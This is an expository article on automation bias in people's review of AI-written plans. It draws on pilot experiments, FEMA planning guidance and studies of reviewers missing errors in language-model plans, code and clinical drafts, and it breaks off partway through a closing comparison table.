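# Automation bias in the review of AI-generated plans

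## What is automation bias, and what does reviewing a plan involve?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to stop looking for other evidence, when that output is wrong. Psychologists described it in the 1990s among airline pilots, whose cockpit computers had begun to work out routes and diagnose faults. Researchers have since studied it in hospitals and the armed forces. It now matters in practice to anyone who approves plans, because a ward manager or a site engineer can ask a language model (an AI system that writes text in reply to a request) for a plan and get several orderly pages within seconds. Somebody who knows the work then has to decide whether to go ahead with the plan.

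Much of the research concerns simpler tasks than reviewing a plan, such as watching gauges or reading X-rays. Applying its results to plans takes care, because a plan can be wrong in more ways than a gauge reading can, and because a reviewer's score depends heavily on the scoring method.

### Origins in the cockpit

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, which have computer displays in place of dials, fly scenarios in which they could make automation-related errors. They used the term automation bias for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a pilot might read the computer's message without checking the instruments behind it. When the pilots later described their decisions, they were also likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that had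 never appeared. A reviewer's own account of checking a plan may therefore be unreliable.

Such errors come in two forms. A commission error is accepting or acting on a wrong proposal from the machine. An omission error is failing to notice a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka measured both in research with Kathleen Mosier, reported to NASA in *Automation*. Eighty undergraduates played a simplified flying task on a desktop computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and recommended a response. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six that needed action, and for another six it gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students knew that the aid was fallible and that the other instruments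 were always right.

Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. The aided group also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23.1% of them followed all six. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing about 82% when the true figure was 94%, so blind faith does not explain these errors. They were undergraduates earning course credit, with nothing at stake, so we can infer little about professionals from the exact rates. The result on missed events is convincing because the unaided group had the same events on the same screen.

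Complacency, a related idea, is slack monitoring of a machine that usually works. It appears when other tasks compete for the person's attention. Researchers long treated it as separate from automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), reviewed the experiments on both and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to each. They found both in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. Their review covers automated and decision support systems and predates language models, so it gives reason to expect problems with AI-written plans but does not measure their size.

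Overreliance means accepting wrong output, and underreliance means rejecting correct output. Both terms describe what a reviewer did, whatever the cause. Underreliance can also do serious damage. The policy brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes a case in which a bias against the automation in the US Navy's AEGIS combat system led to harm. A remedy that made reviewers reject everything would eliminate overreliance but be useless, because they would also reject all correct output.

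Automation bias is easily confused with overreliance, which is broader. Suppose an engineer approves a plan with a wrong load calculation. The engineer may have skipped checking it because the machine's figures looked neat, or may not know how to do the calculation and would have made the same mistake alone. Both cases are overreliance, but only the first is automation bias. To tell them apart, a study needs a comparison group of people who worked without the machine, which many studies of AI-written text lack.

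### What a plan contains

The US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) publishes *Comprehensive Preparedness Guide 101* to explain what belongs in a plan to officials preparing for floods, fires and attacks. The guide starts with goals (the outcomes that people and equipment are there to achieve) and objectives (the specific actions that lead to them). It then separates facts, which are verified information such as a terrain map or an inventory of supplies, from assumptions, which planners accept as true because they lack the facts. Planners preparing for a flood may have to assume where the water will come over and how fast it will rise, then replace those assumptions with measurements when the flood arrives.

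Planners identify the steps next. According to FEMA, they have identified a task correctly when they can say what the action is, who is responsible for it, when it should happen, how long it takes and how much time there is, what has to happen before it, what happens after it, and what resources the responsible person needs. In a separate pass for resources, planners list everything the tasks require without asking whether it exists, match the list against what they have, and record the shortfalls, including those that nobody can fix.

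Finally, the guide has provisions for things going wrong. It calls for decision points, which are moments when a leader expects to choose between courses of action, and for a search for single points of failure, which are tasks whose failure would cause the whole operation to fail.

An AI-written plan may be shorter and less formal, and it may be a plan for the AI itself. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) study plans of this kind, in which a system lists its proposed steps before drafting a document. These plans have the same parts, though some are implicit. A six-step plan for summarising customer reviews rests on assumptions about which reviews matter and what the reader wants, even if it doesn't state them.

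### Why a plan is harder to check than an answer

A reviewer usually can't check a plan against a single right answer, because several plans may be acceptable. FEMA tells planning teams always to consider at least two courses of action, since a single option may prove inadequate, and more than one may pass. Similarly, a pilot reviewing a computer's flight plan may have more than one defensible way around a storm. A difference between the plan and the one the reviewer would have written is therefore weak evidence of error. FEMA's criteria, which are adequacy, feasibility, acceptability, completeness and compliance, also leave room for judgement. FEMA acknowledges that acceptability is largely subjective, but says the analysis of feasibility should be rigorous and standardised.

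A reviewer may notice a wrong number while reading a plan, but to notice a missing step they need their own idea of the complete job. People are poor at this even in their own field. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 2012), a reprint of research from the 1970s, describes a study in which car mechanics saw a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might not start into categories. Several categories had been removed, and the mechanics estimated how often each remaining one would be to blame. To account for the missing causes, they raised their estimate for "other problems", but only about half as much as they should have. People who were not mechanics did much worse. People seem to mistake a tidy list for a complete one. The participants were estimating frequencies, not approving anything, but a reviewer reading an orderly plan has to resist much the same impression.

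The real test of a plan usually comes late, but in one area of computer science it can come early. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) deals with puzzles such as Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes around a warehouse. A program called VAL checks whether each action's preconditions hold when it happens and whether the final state meets the goal. If the plan is invalid, VAL identifies the first action that fails. VAL can do this because a formal specification lists every object and every legal move. Nobody has such a specification for a hospital ward or a building site. FEMA recommends exercises as a substitute, in which the people involved rehearse the plan and find out what fails, but an exercise takes far more work than reading the plan, and most workplace plans never get one.

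Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, contrasts two uses of AI. Software that marks a suspicious patch on a mammogram helps doctors find more cancers, and a doctor can easily check the mark by looking at the patch. In a trial, access to the language model GPT-4 did not measurably improve physicians' reasoning about complex cases (a median score of 76% with it and 74% without), although the model alone scored 92%. Sánchez suggests that checking an open-ended conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it independently, but labels this a hypothesis because the trial did not test it. If it holds for diagnoses, it probably holds more strongly for plans, which link many conclusions. The reviewer would then have to redo much of the work the machine was supposed to save.

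Under that pressure, people check something easier. In *Waypoint* (2026), an interview study about coding agents (AI systems that write and change software on request), six participants described skimming the agent's plan, limiting the time they spent on it, or accepting it without review. One would read at most a page before accepting. Participants often checked whether the agent had understood their request but not whether its proposal would work. Interviews with a small group cannot show how common this habit is. The substitution is easy, though, because reviewers can compare a plan with their request from memory, while finding out whether it will work may require a phone call.

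### Kinds of substantive error

A substantive error is a fault that would make the plan fail or do harm if somebody carried it out. Faults of wording or layout, such as a misspelt heading, are cosmetic unless they could have these effects. A misspelt drug name, for example, may be fatal. Ghosh and colleagues note that no single earlier study comprehensively classifies errors in AI plans. The six kinds below draw on the lists that AI researchers use and on the emergency planners' criteria. The examples are invented but ordinary.

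| Kind of error | Example | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| Missing step | A clinic's plan for replacing its records software never has anyone copy the patients' allergy notes before the old system closes | Knowledge of how the work is done |
| False assumption | A café's opening plan takes it for granted that the lease allows cooking | The lease |
| Wrong order or dependency | A builder's schedule has the plasterers close the walls before the electrician runs the cables | The plan itself, for a reader who knows the trade |
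| Unavailable resource | A night rota needs three qualified nurses on a ward that employs two | The staff list |
| Ignored uncertainty | A festival timetable allows four weeks for a permit that takes anywhere from three to ten | Records of past applications |
| Invented source | A safety plan relies on a clause that does not exist in the regulation it cites | The regulation |

The right-hand column explains much of the difficulty. A reviewer can find only the builder's mistake by reading alone, and even that requires knowing something about walls. To find any of the others, the reviewer must consult a document, a colleague or their own experience of the job, and automation bias cuts short this search for other evidence.

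Some of these errors also appear in tests of AI planners. *GNNVerifier* (2026) sorts the faults in raw AI plans into classes that include missing intermediate steps and dependency errors, in which the output of one step does not fit the input of the next. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) has separate classes for steps that reach a conclusion before the necessary work is complete, steps that need results not yet obtained, and steps that call on tools or data that do not exist. Both papers concern software agents working with a defined set of tools, where false assumptions about the outside world, absent staff and unpredictable delays are less likely to arise. FEMA's guide addresses these problems directly by requiring valid assumptions and a plan that available resources can deliver in time.

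These kinds of flaw overlap. The rota with a nonexistent third nurse also rests on a false assumption, and a timetable that ignores delays may also lack a step for chasing the permit. Ghosh and colleagues include another kind, the unnecessary step, in their experiment on whether questions about a plan's assumptions help reviewers. An unnecessary step usually wastes effort but does no other harm, so it counts as substantive only when it uses time or money the rest of the plan needs.

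### How to score a review

Take 100 plans, of which 80 are sound and 20 contain one substantive error each. A reviewer goes through them with this result:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound plans | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Flawed plans | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

The reviewer made the right decision on 76 sound plans and 5 flawed ones, so overall accuracy is 81%, only one percentage point above the 80% that approving every plan unread would have scored. The catch rate, the share of errors that a reviewer finds, is 5 out of 20, or 25%. The other 15 errors are misses. The 4 sound plans that the reviewer rejected are false alarms, and they make up 5% of the sound plans. In medical papers, the catch rate is usually called sensitivity, and specificity is the share of sound cases that a reviewer correctly passes, here 95%.

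A reviewer can therefore have high overall accuracy but catch few flawed plans when sound plans greatly outnumber flawed ones, because the score then consists mostly of easy approvals. A second reviewer might catch 15 of the 20 flawed plans and wrongly reject 14 of the 80 sound ones. That reviewer's accuracy is also 81%, but with three times the catch rate. An organisation's choice between the two should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If approving a flawed plan does ten times the harm of rejecting a sound one, the first reviewer's mistakes add up to 154 units of harm and the second's to 64, compared with 200 for approving everything.

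Accuracy becomes even more misleading as planning software improves. Suppose only 5 plans in 100 are flawed, and the first reviewer still catches a quarter of the flawed plans and rejects 5% of the sound ones. The reviewer's accuracy rises to 91.5%, which is still below the 95% that a reviewer would get by approving every plan.

Skitka's experiment with students shows the same problem in practice. The aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aid helped a great deal on the 88 events where it worked properly, which more than made up for the events it led people to miss. An evaluator who looked only at the total would have recommended the aid, perhaps rightly, but would not have known that it made people much worse at noticing what it failed to report.

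Even the catch rate can be misleading. If a reviewer rejects a flawed plan because of its tone but overlooks a missing step, a count of rejections would still include that as a catch. Studies that ask reviewers to name the fault avoid this problem. A reviewer may also reject a plan after finding only one of several errors, so researchers may count errors found instead of plans rejected. The two counts can give quite different results for the same reviews.

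The larger obstacle is that calculating a catch rate requires knowing how many errors the plans contained. Researchers solve this with seeded errors, which they put into plans on purpose. Ghosh and colleagues seeded faults that could plausibly come from a misread request or incomplete reasoning. An ordinary office doesn't know how many errors its plans contain. Its records would show 91 plans approved and 9 sent back, but the office would not learn that 15 of the approved plans should have been sent back until people began to carry them out.

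## What happened when pilots reviewed computer-made flight plans?

An office can't count the flawed plans it approves, but an experimenter can choose a situation that the computer is bound to handle badly and count how many experienced people accept its plan. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) did this with 30 airline pilots in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*. Their program was not a language model, but the experiment is close to the review of AI-written plans because the reviewers were practitioners judging a whole plan. A comparison group planned the same flights without any proposal from the computer.

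The pilots came from eight major airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours commercially. A companion report for NASA by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, gives the range as 1,200 to 28,000 hours. Neither paper found an apparent link between experience and performance. The pilots' task was to change the route of an aircraft already in the air, which is called en-route planning. One screen showed a map with the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second showed fuel, arrival time and turbulence for up to four routes. The pilots talked through their thinking as they worked.

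### Three versions of one tool

The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three versions of the planning tool.

In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on navigation points in sequence. The program then worked out the fuel, the arrival time and the best altitudes, but it never proposed a route. In the constraints version, the pilot could also ask for a route by setting a destination and the most turbulence and rain he would accept. The program then found the shortest route within those limits. In the third version, the program proposed a route as soon as the case appeared on the screen. It searched for a route with no turbulence or rain and drew its proposal in orange beside the original route in green. These pilots could also set their own limits or sketch, and they were told that they could accept either plan "or develop your own".

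All three groups could look at the same weather. Even the pilots who sketched had a computer calculating their fuel use, so the experiment compares kinds of computer help and has no unaided group.

Each pilot went through four cases in the same order, all with thunderstorms on or near the planned route. The table gives the number of pilots, out of ten, who made each choice.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | Constraints | Immediate proposal |
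|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program's route, close to the north of the storms | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | North, the more efficient direction | 6 | 9 | 10 |
| 3 | The program's eastern route, a poor one | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | North, the program's direction | 5 | 5 | 7 |

### A route between two storms

In Case 3, the aircraft was two minutes out of Cheyenne, flying to San Antonio. Storms were scattered over a wide area, some with tops at 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb no higher than 33,000. A route to the west was better than the program's eastern route, which ran between two large, severe storms and extremely close to the forecast position of an intense one. Summer thunderstorms in Texas are notoriously volatile, and the two storms could have merged across the aircraft's path.

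The program made this mistake because it could not account for the chance that a storm would depart from its forecast path. If every storm followed the forecast exactly, the eastern route would be free of rain and turbulence. Layton and colleagues chose the case because of this weakness and built it on real weather data, so they did not have to plant an error. The weakness also had a perverse effect on pilots who asked the program for a route. It sent those who demanded no turbulence and no rain east between the storms, but sent those who would accept a little of each west.

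One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose the eastern route, which he had drawn himself. Three of the ten in the constraints group chose it, as did four of the ten who saw it at once. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that one design "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment". The groups were too small to support that claim. If the versions made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as one against four in about three out of ten experiments of this size (Fisher's exact test, p about 0.30). The true rate in the group where four of ten chose the route could be anywhere from roughly 12% to 74%. Researchers would need more than thirty pilots per version to have a good chance of detecting a real rise from 10% to 40%.

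The order of the cases also complicates the results, because the pilots in the third group had already seen two good proposals before Case 3, which may have made them more willing to accept a bad one. Regular users of a planning program would be in much the same position, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the earlier proposals from the effect of the bad proposal itself.

Case 1 is firmer evidence that a proposal changes how people plan. The program's route was reasonable, and nine out of ten pilots in each of the two groups that could get it from the program chose it. Only two of the sketching pilots chose the same route, and six flew further north, leaving more room around the storms. Fisher's exact test comparing the sketching and immediate-proposal groups gives a p of about 0.005, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

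Layton and colleagues attribute the difference to what the pilots were looking at. A pilot who sketched his route leg by leg had to zoom in on the point where he could either stay north or turn towards his destination. At that scale he could see that the turn passed close to the forecast storm, which seems to have made him consider that the forecast might be wrong. "Let's take a look at how much further north we could go," one said. Of the 20 pilots in the other groups, 18 viewed the finished route on the national map and decided that it looked all right. One of them said he wanted to "check and make sure", then looked at the arrival time and the fuel, but the program had calculated both figures and neither was evidence of whether the storm might move.

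The researchers had expected pilots who saw a proposal to think less about uncertainty in the weather, but had not foreseen that this would matter in Case 1. They admit that, while designing the experiment, they unintentionally behaved like the pilots in the third group.

### Rejecting a plan on a single criterion

In Case 3, the group that chose the bad route most often had also explored the most. Nine of its ten pilots worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketching pilots and three of the constraints pilots. At least three of the four pilots in the group who accepted the bad route had therefore explored alternatives.

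Several pilots went wrong in the same way. After seeing the program's eastern route, they produced a western one, either by sketching it or by relaxing the limits and asking the program for another. They called up the turbulence forecast, found moderate turbulence at some altitudes over the last third of the western route, and rejected that route. With no third option, they went back to the eastern one. One pilot compared the proposal with his original route before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, rejected it because of turbulence up to 29,000 feet, and accepted the proposal. In the debriefing, he told the researchers that he preferred the western route.

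Psychologists call this strategy elimination by aspects. A person rejects an option as soon as it fails on one criterion, without weighing its other merits. This saves effort and works well enough for ruling out flats that are over budget, but it is a poor way to review a plan, because a fault in the alternative is not evidence that the proposal is sound.

Turbulence was also a particularly poor criterion for comparing the routes, because the program had designed the eastern route to have no forecast turbulence. The main danger of that route was that the forecast might be wrong, and the pilots who accepted it showed no sign of having considered this. The turbulence on the western route could also be avoided. One pilot in the constraints group found moderate turbulence on a western route he had sketched, raised the altitude of that leg, and eventually chose to fly the route.

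The sketching pilot who chose the eastern route made this kind of mistake without a machine's proposal. He picked his next navigation point by its distance from the nearest storm, picked the one after that the same way, and never compared the whole eastern route with the whole western one. He also used the forecast map for the first part of the flight when he should have used the current one, which showed no storms in the area that worried him. He too said afterwards that the western route was clearly preferable. A pilot with a proposal on the screen can reach a bad plan with less work, because the proposal is still there after he has ruled out everything else.

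Layton and colleagues call "overreliance" a "rather shallow" label for what happened. It describes the outcome, since all four pilots made a commission error, but the researchers object that it doesn't explain the error. If the pilots had accepted the computer's plan blindly, telling them to consider an alternative might have prevented the error, but nearly all of them had already considered one. They needed to ask the same questions about both routes, including what would happen if the forecast was wrong. This account is based on what the pilots said while they worked, which is better evidence than their later memories would be, although a pilot may well have had doubts that he didn't voice.

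The computer's proposal was an orange line on a map, with a few figures for time and fuel, so persuasive writing played no part in how the pilots responded.

### What the proposals were good for

In Case 2, a solid line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Oakland to Joliet, and a pilot could go around either end. The southern route was tempting because the storm there looked smaller. But it had headwinds, while the north had tailwinds, so southern routes took about eight minutes longer and used about 3% more fuel. Of the ten pilots who sketched routes, four went south, and three of the ten had never opened the wind display. All ten pilots who received an immediate proposal from the program went north, as it suggested.

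Layton and colleagues report a significant difference between the three groups (chi-square test, p < 0.044). That test is unreliable with counts this small, and Fisher's exact test on the sketching and immediate-proposal groups gives a p of about 0.09. The evidence that proposals helped in Case 2 is therefore only somewhat stronger than the evidence that they hurt in Case 3.

In Case 2, nine of the ten pilots in the constraints group chose the right direction, but this owed little to careful review. Only three of them checked the winds, which were the decisive factor, compared with seven in the sketching group. Luck may also have played a part, because the program searched for the shortest route, the two directions were nearly equal in length, and the winds happened to favour the one it picked. As with Skitka's students, a good overall result hid a weakness in the review.

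Sketching had other drawbacks. In Case 1, two sketching pilots left their original route later than they should have, which wasted fuel. In Case 3, two sketching pilots made six attempts each before settling on a route, and another went round the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Navigation points can be combined in a great many ways, and a computer searches them far better than a person can.

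These drawbacks differ in kind from the danger in Case 3. Every route that pilots chose in Cases 1, 2 and 4 was acceptable, though some were slow, whereas the eastern route in Case 3 put the aircraft between two severe storms. Whether an airline should want immediate proposals depends on how often the program misjudges the weather, which can't be estimated from four hand-picked cases. The pilots liked the tool, and one praised it by saying that using it was "like delegating responsibility".

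Case 4 shows why agreement with the program is a poor measure of bias. A single storm was near Dallas, on the way from Albuquerque to New Orleans. The northern route was three minutes shorter and used about 2% less fuel, but it broke a rule of thumb that pilots should pass upwind of a thunderstorm. Ten of the 30 pilots went south. Seven of the ten who received an immediate proposal went north, compared with five in each of the other groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Layton and colleagues say there is no objective way to decide which pilots were right, so nobody could count the extra two as errors.

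### Dispatchers and early proposals

The researchers ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights and follow them from the ground, and described it in a second NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*. In *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) drew on both groups, 57 people in all. They call a program brittle if it tends to fail in situations that its designers did not anticipate or that they simplified away. The usual safeguard is to have a person make the final decision, but they conclude that this safeguard depends heavily on what the program does first. A recommendation seen early in a person's own evaluation can change how they see the situation and judge the alternatives, and a poor one can strongly push them towards a poor decision.

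The finding also held for dispatchers. The pilots' results, however, are better evidence about the effect of having a proposal than about the effect of its timing. In Case 1, nine out of ten pilots chose the program's route whether it appeared at once or only on request, and in Case 3 the two groups differed by a single pilot. Pilots who had to request a proposal often did so after only a brief look at the weather, so they also saw it early. A proper test of timing would require one group to reach a judgement before seeing the program's proposal.

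Layton and colleagues suggest several changes to the program, none of which they tested. It could show the best route in each direction, so that the pilot has to look at the weather to choose between them. It could also warn the pilot when a route passes too close to a developing storm, or withhold such routes. They add that pilots might fixate on the routes shown and miss a better one. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) compares systems that recommend a decision in an emergency with one that recommends nothing and helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight. Systems of the first kind push pilots to reason backward from the recommendation.

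Dispatchers now work with AI software that suggests routes. According to the magazine Aerospace America, those at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from a program called Flyways during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. They were not approving every suggestion automatically, although many of the suggestions concerned small savings that a busy dispatcher could safely ignore. The figure also doesn't show whether the dispatchers accepted the right suggestions.

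## How often do people miss errors in plans and drafts written by language models?

People who review a language model's work have to read text or code, whereas the pilots judged a line on a map. In the studies described here, reviewers missed between half and nearly nine-tenths of the errors. Only one of these rates is for plans, and the reviewers in that study were paid online participants. In the other studies, people with some programming skill checked code, and doctors checked messages and summaries.

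### Trust in plans for everyday tasks

For *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju recruited 248 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid study participants. Each participant worked with an AI assistant on six tasks: two currency trades, a credit card payment, a television repair booking, some alarms, two flights and a week's trip to Japan. The assistant wrote a numbered plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulation. Participants earned £8.10 an hour, plus 5p for every good plan and every correct result.

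About half of the participants, 121 people, could edit the plans by rewriting, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The other 127 could not edit them. In each group, about half could correct the assistant's actions as it worked. The researchers rated every plan from 1 to 5, with 5 meaning that the plan covered the whole request with all the necessary details. Before any edits, the plans for the alarms, the flights and the trip were rated 5, those for the card payment and the repair 3, and the one for the currency trades 2.

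Calibrated trust measures whether people trust good plans and distrust flawed ones. For each task, participants answered yes or no to whether they trusted that the plan could lead to a correct outcome. They scored 1 if they trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted a plan rated lower, and 0 otherwise. If 20 out of 100 people distrust a flawed plan, its average score is 0.20.

Across the four groups, average scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.27 on the flawed plans and from 0.75 to 0.97 on the good ones. Participants scored low on flawed plans and high on good ones because they trusted nearly all of them. The average over all six tasks was 0.50, which a participant could also have scored by trusting every plan without reading it.

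The cleanest comparison comes from the 127 participants who couldn't edit, because they all judged the same plans. Their published averages imply 48 "no" answers out of 381 for the three flawed plans, and the same number for the three good ones. Their catch rate and false-alarm rate were therefore both about 13%, so as a group they showed no ability to tell flawed plans from good ones. Three times as many people distrusted the good plan for Japan (24) as distrusted the flawed plan for the television repair (8). Experience with language models had a correlation of only 0.05 with calibrated trust in the plans.

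The measure has a weakness, though, because participants answered a question about the outcome but the researchers scored the answers by the quality of the plan, and flawed plans often turned out well. The card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, yet the assistant made the payment correctly for 78% of the participants who left everything to it. Trusting that plan was therefore reasonable, but the researchers scored it as a mistake. The plan for Japan was sound, but the assistant tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request, and only 6% of the same participants got the right trip. Across the experiment, plans rated 3 or 4 led to a correct result 59% of the time, compared with 67% for plans rated 5.

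### Two trades in one step

The currency plan does not have this problem, because its flaw ruined the result whenever nobody fixed it. The task was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and to sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The plan began with logging in to the account, and its next step, "Conduct foreign exchange transactions", had the purchase and the sale as sub-steps. The assistant turned each main step into a single action, so it logged in and bought the euros but never sold the dollars.

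None of the 127 participants who could not change the plan got a correct result. This includes the 64 who supervised the assistant's actions, because they could not add a step once the assistant had started. Only 20 of the 127 had distrusted the plan.

The flaw is unusual because nothing in the plan's wording was wrong, and a bank clerk following it would have made both trades. To notice the problem, a participant had to remember from the tutorial that the assistant took only one action per main step, and apply that rule to a list that looked sensible. So the result is good evidence that people overlook mismatches between a plan and whoever will carry it out, but weaker evidence about faults that common sense or knowledge of the job could reveal.

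Participants who could edit had a button for splitting a step in two, which was all the currency plan needed. About 14 of the 121 ended up with both trades done, and the plan's average rating rose from 2.0 to 2.3 in one editing group and 2.4 in the other. Of the 121, 104 edited at least one plan, but their changes lowered the ratings of the other five plans. The card plan fell from 3.0 to 2.9, the repair plan to 2.7 in one group and 2.9 in the other, and the good plans from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, as one would expect if participants couldn't tell which plans needed work. One of them wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)." Editing also made the tasks more mentally demanding and frustrating, and left participants less confident about the plans.

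### Code that passes its checks

Programmers can run code before accepting it, which should make errors easier to find. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who knew at least basic Python. Each used a coding agent to write six short functions, such as one that adds up what a member owes. By design, two functions were correct, two failed visibly and two contained a silent defect, which broke one of the written requirements but still passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in the work. The instructions explained that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, try it on their own examples and question the agent.

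Participants readily recognised the visible failures, which came with a comment pointing to the problem. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%).

Few of the misses came from doing nothing. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory checks. What they checked mattered more:

| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 |
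| Checked something that the task's requirements put at risk | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. In 23 cases, the extra checking was generic. Participants reran the example that came with the task, or told the agent to check its own work without saying what to look for. In five cases, a participant had output on the screen that exposed the defect but didn't see what the output meant. One participant said of the tests and the compulsory checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

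In the billing task, the function was supposed to subtract refunds from a member's total, but it ignored them. Testing it with a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the total should be zero. Testing it with a cancelled charge would not, even though that is a sensible test. Nine of the 12 people given this defect fixed it. In another task, the function had to merge overlapping classes in a timetable, but it also wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Only one of 12 people fixed that defect. A reader of the instructions would probably not guess that one defect was so much harder than the other, and the researchers' pilot sessions gave no sign of it.

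Participants were usually confident in the solution even when they had missed a defect. On a five-point scale, their average confidence that it met every requirement was 4.50 for the billing task and 4.08 for the timetable, and they gave a rating of 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect. Their confidence was therefore almost no help in telling whether they had missed one. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with the same person's usual rating. The 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, nearly a point more thorough on the task where they caught it.

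Halfway through, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. The share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They did extra checks no more often, but chose better what to check. The gain may come partly from practice and partly from feedback, which reviewers in ordinary offices seldom get so soon.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct function came in between. Those 11 cases come from six people, so the drop could be due in large part to who they were.

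Participants who rated themselves as more skilled fixed a larger share of their silent defects. The six beginners fixed 17%, the 23 intermediate programmers 39% and the seven advanced ones 57%. However, the stakes were low, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because of that.

### Doctors, teachers and radiologists

Some clinics now use AI to draft doctors' replies to messages that patients send through a website called a patient portal. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors 18 such drafts, including four with planted errors that were either factual mistakes or harmful omissions. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two-thirds of the flawed drafts, according to the PcMED Project's summary for clinicians, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors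 in AI Generated Responses*. All but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error, according to *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* in Medical Economics.

According to epocrates, a reference service for doctors, 35% to 45% of the flawed drafts were sent unchanged, or seven to nine doctors out of 20. But 13 to 15 doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, so four to eight edited the draft and left the error in. A clinic that treated edits as evidence of careful review would count these doctors as careful reviewers. Counting edits or tests would also include the people who edited their plans without fixing them and the programmers who ran tests that couldn't have found the defect.

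*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), which compares human and automated checking, notes that the doctors caught omissions about as often as factual errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. This is mildly surprising, given how badly the car mechanics allowed for causes missing from a list. But four drafts are too few to establish whether omissions are harder to catch, and a doctor's reply to a patient is much shorter than most plans.

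Neither the online participants nor the programmers had a comparison group that worked without the machine, so their misses measure overreliance and not automation bias alone. An experiment with 1,300 teachers comes closer to isolating automation bias. *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*, in The Educator, reports that teachers reviewed identical student work with the same deliberately wrong grade, labeled as coming from either an AI or another teacher. When the grade was too harsh, teachers were more willing to raise it if they thought a colleague had given it, and what the researchers call the grading fairness gap was 22% larger under the AI label. When the grade was too generous, the label made no statistical difference, according to PsyPost. Because only the label varied, it must have caused the difference for harsh grades. However, a grade is far simpler than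 a plan, and the 22% compares two groups, so it can't be converted into the share of errors that teachers caught.

Professionals do better when their whole task is to look for errors. In *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists marked up reports containing zero to seven errors planted by the researchers. They logged an average of 0.1 errors in the clean reports, 1.3 in those with one or two, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. They were clearly responding to real errors and raised few false alarms. But dividing the errors logged by the errors planted would not give a catch rate, because the totals don't show whether the logged errors were the planted ones.

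The researchers had meant every planted error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings they marked to be insignificant. In any study with planted errors, a reviewer who lets through a fault that practitioners consider harmless may be showing good judgement.

In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians found 50.4% of the important omissions in AI-written medical summaries while they had the original document beside them. The clinicians co-wrote the paper, so they knew what it was about and had strong reason to check carefully. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors.

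None of these professionals reviewed a treatment, care, lesson or project plan. Of all these studies, the 1994 flight-planning experiment comes closest to testing how practitioners judge a whole plan, but its flawed plan was only a single route.

### Comparing the catch rates

The table shows the main results. Its figures for online participants cover only the 127 who couldn't edit, and "caught" there means that they distrusted the plan.

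| Study | Reviewers | What they reviewed | Error | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | 127 online participants | Plan for two currency trades | Two actions merged into one step | 16% |
| He and colleagues | The same 127 | Plan for a card payment | Missing step | 16% |
| He and colleagues | The same 127 | Plan for a repair booking | Final step that matched none of the assistant's actions | 6% |
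| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who knew Python | Short functions | Silent defects | 39% (8% to 75%, depending on the task) |
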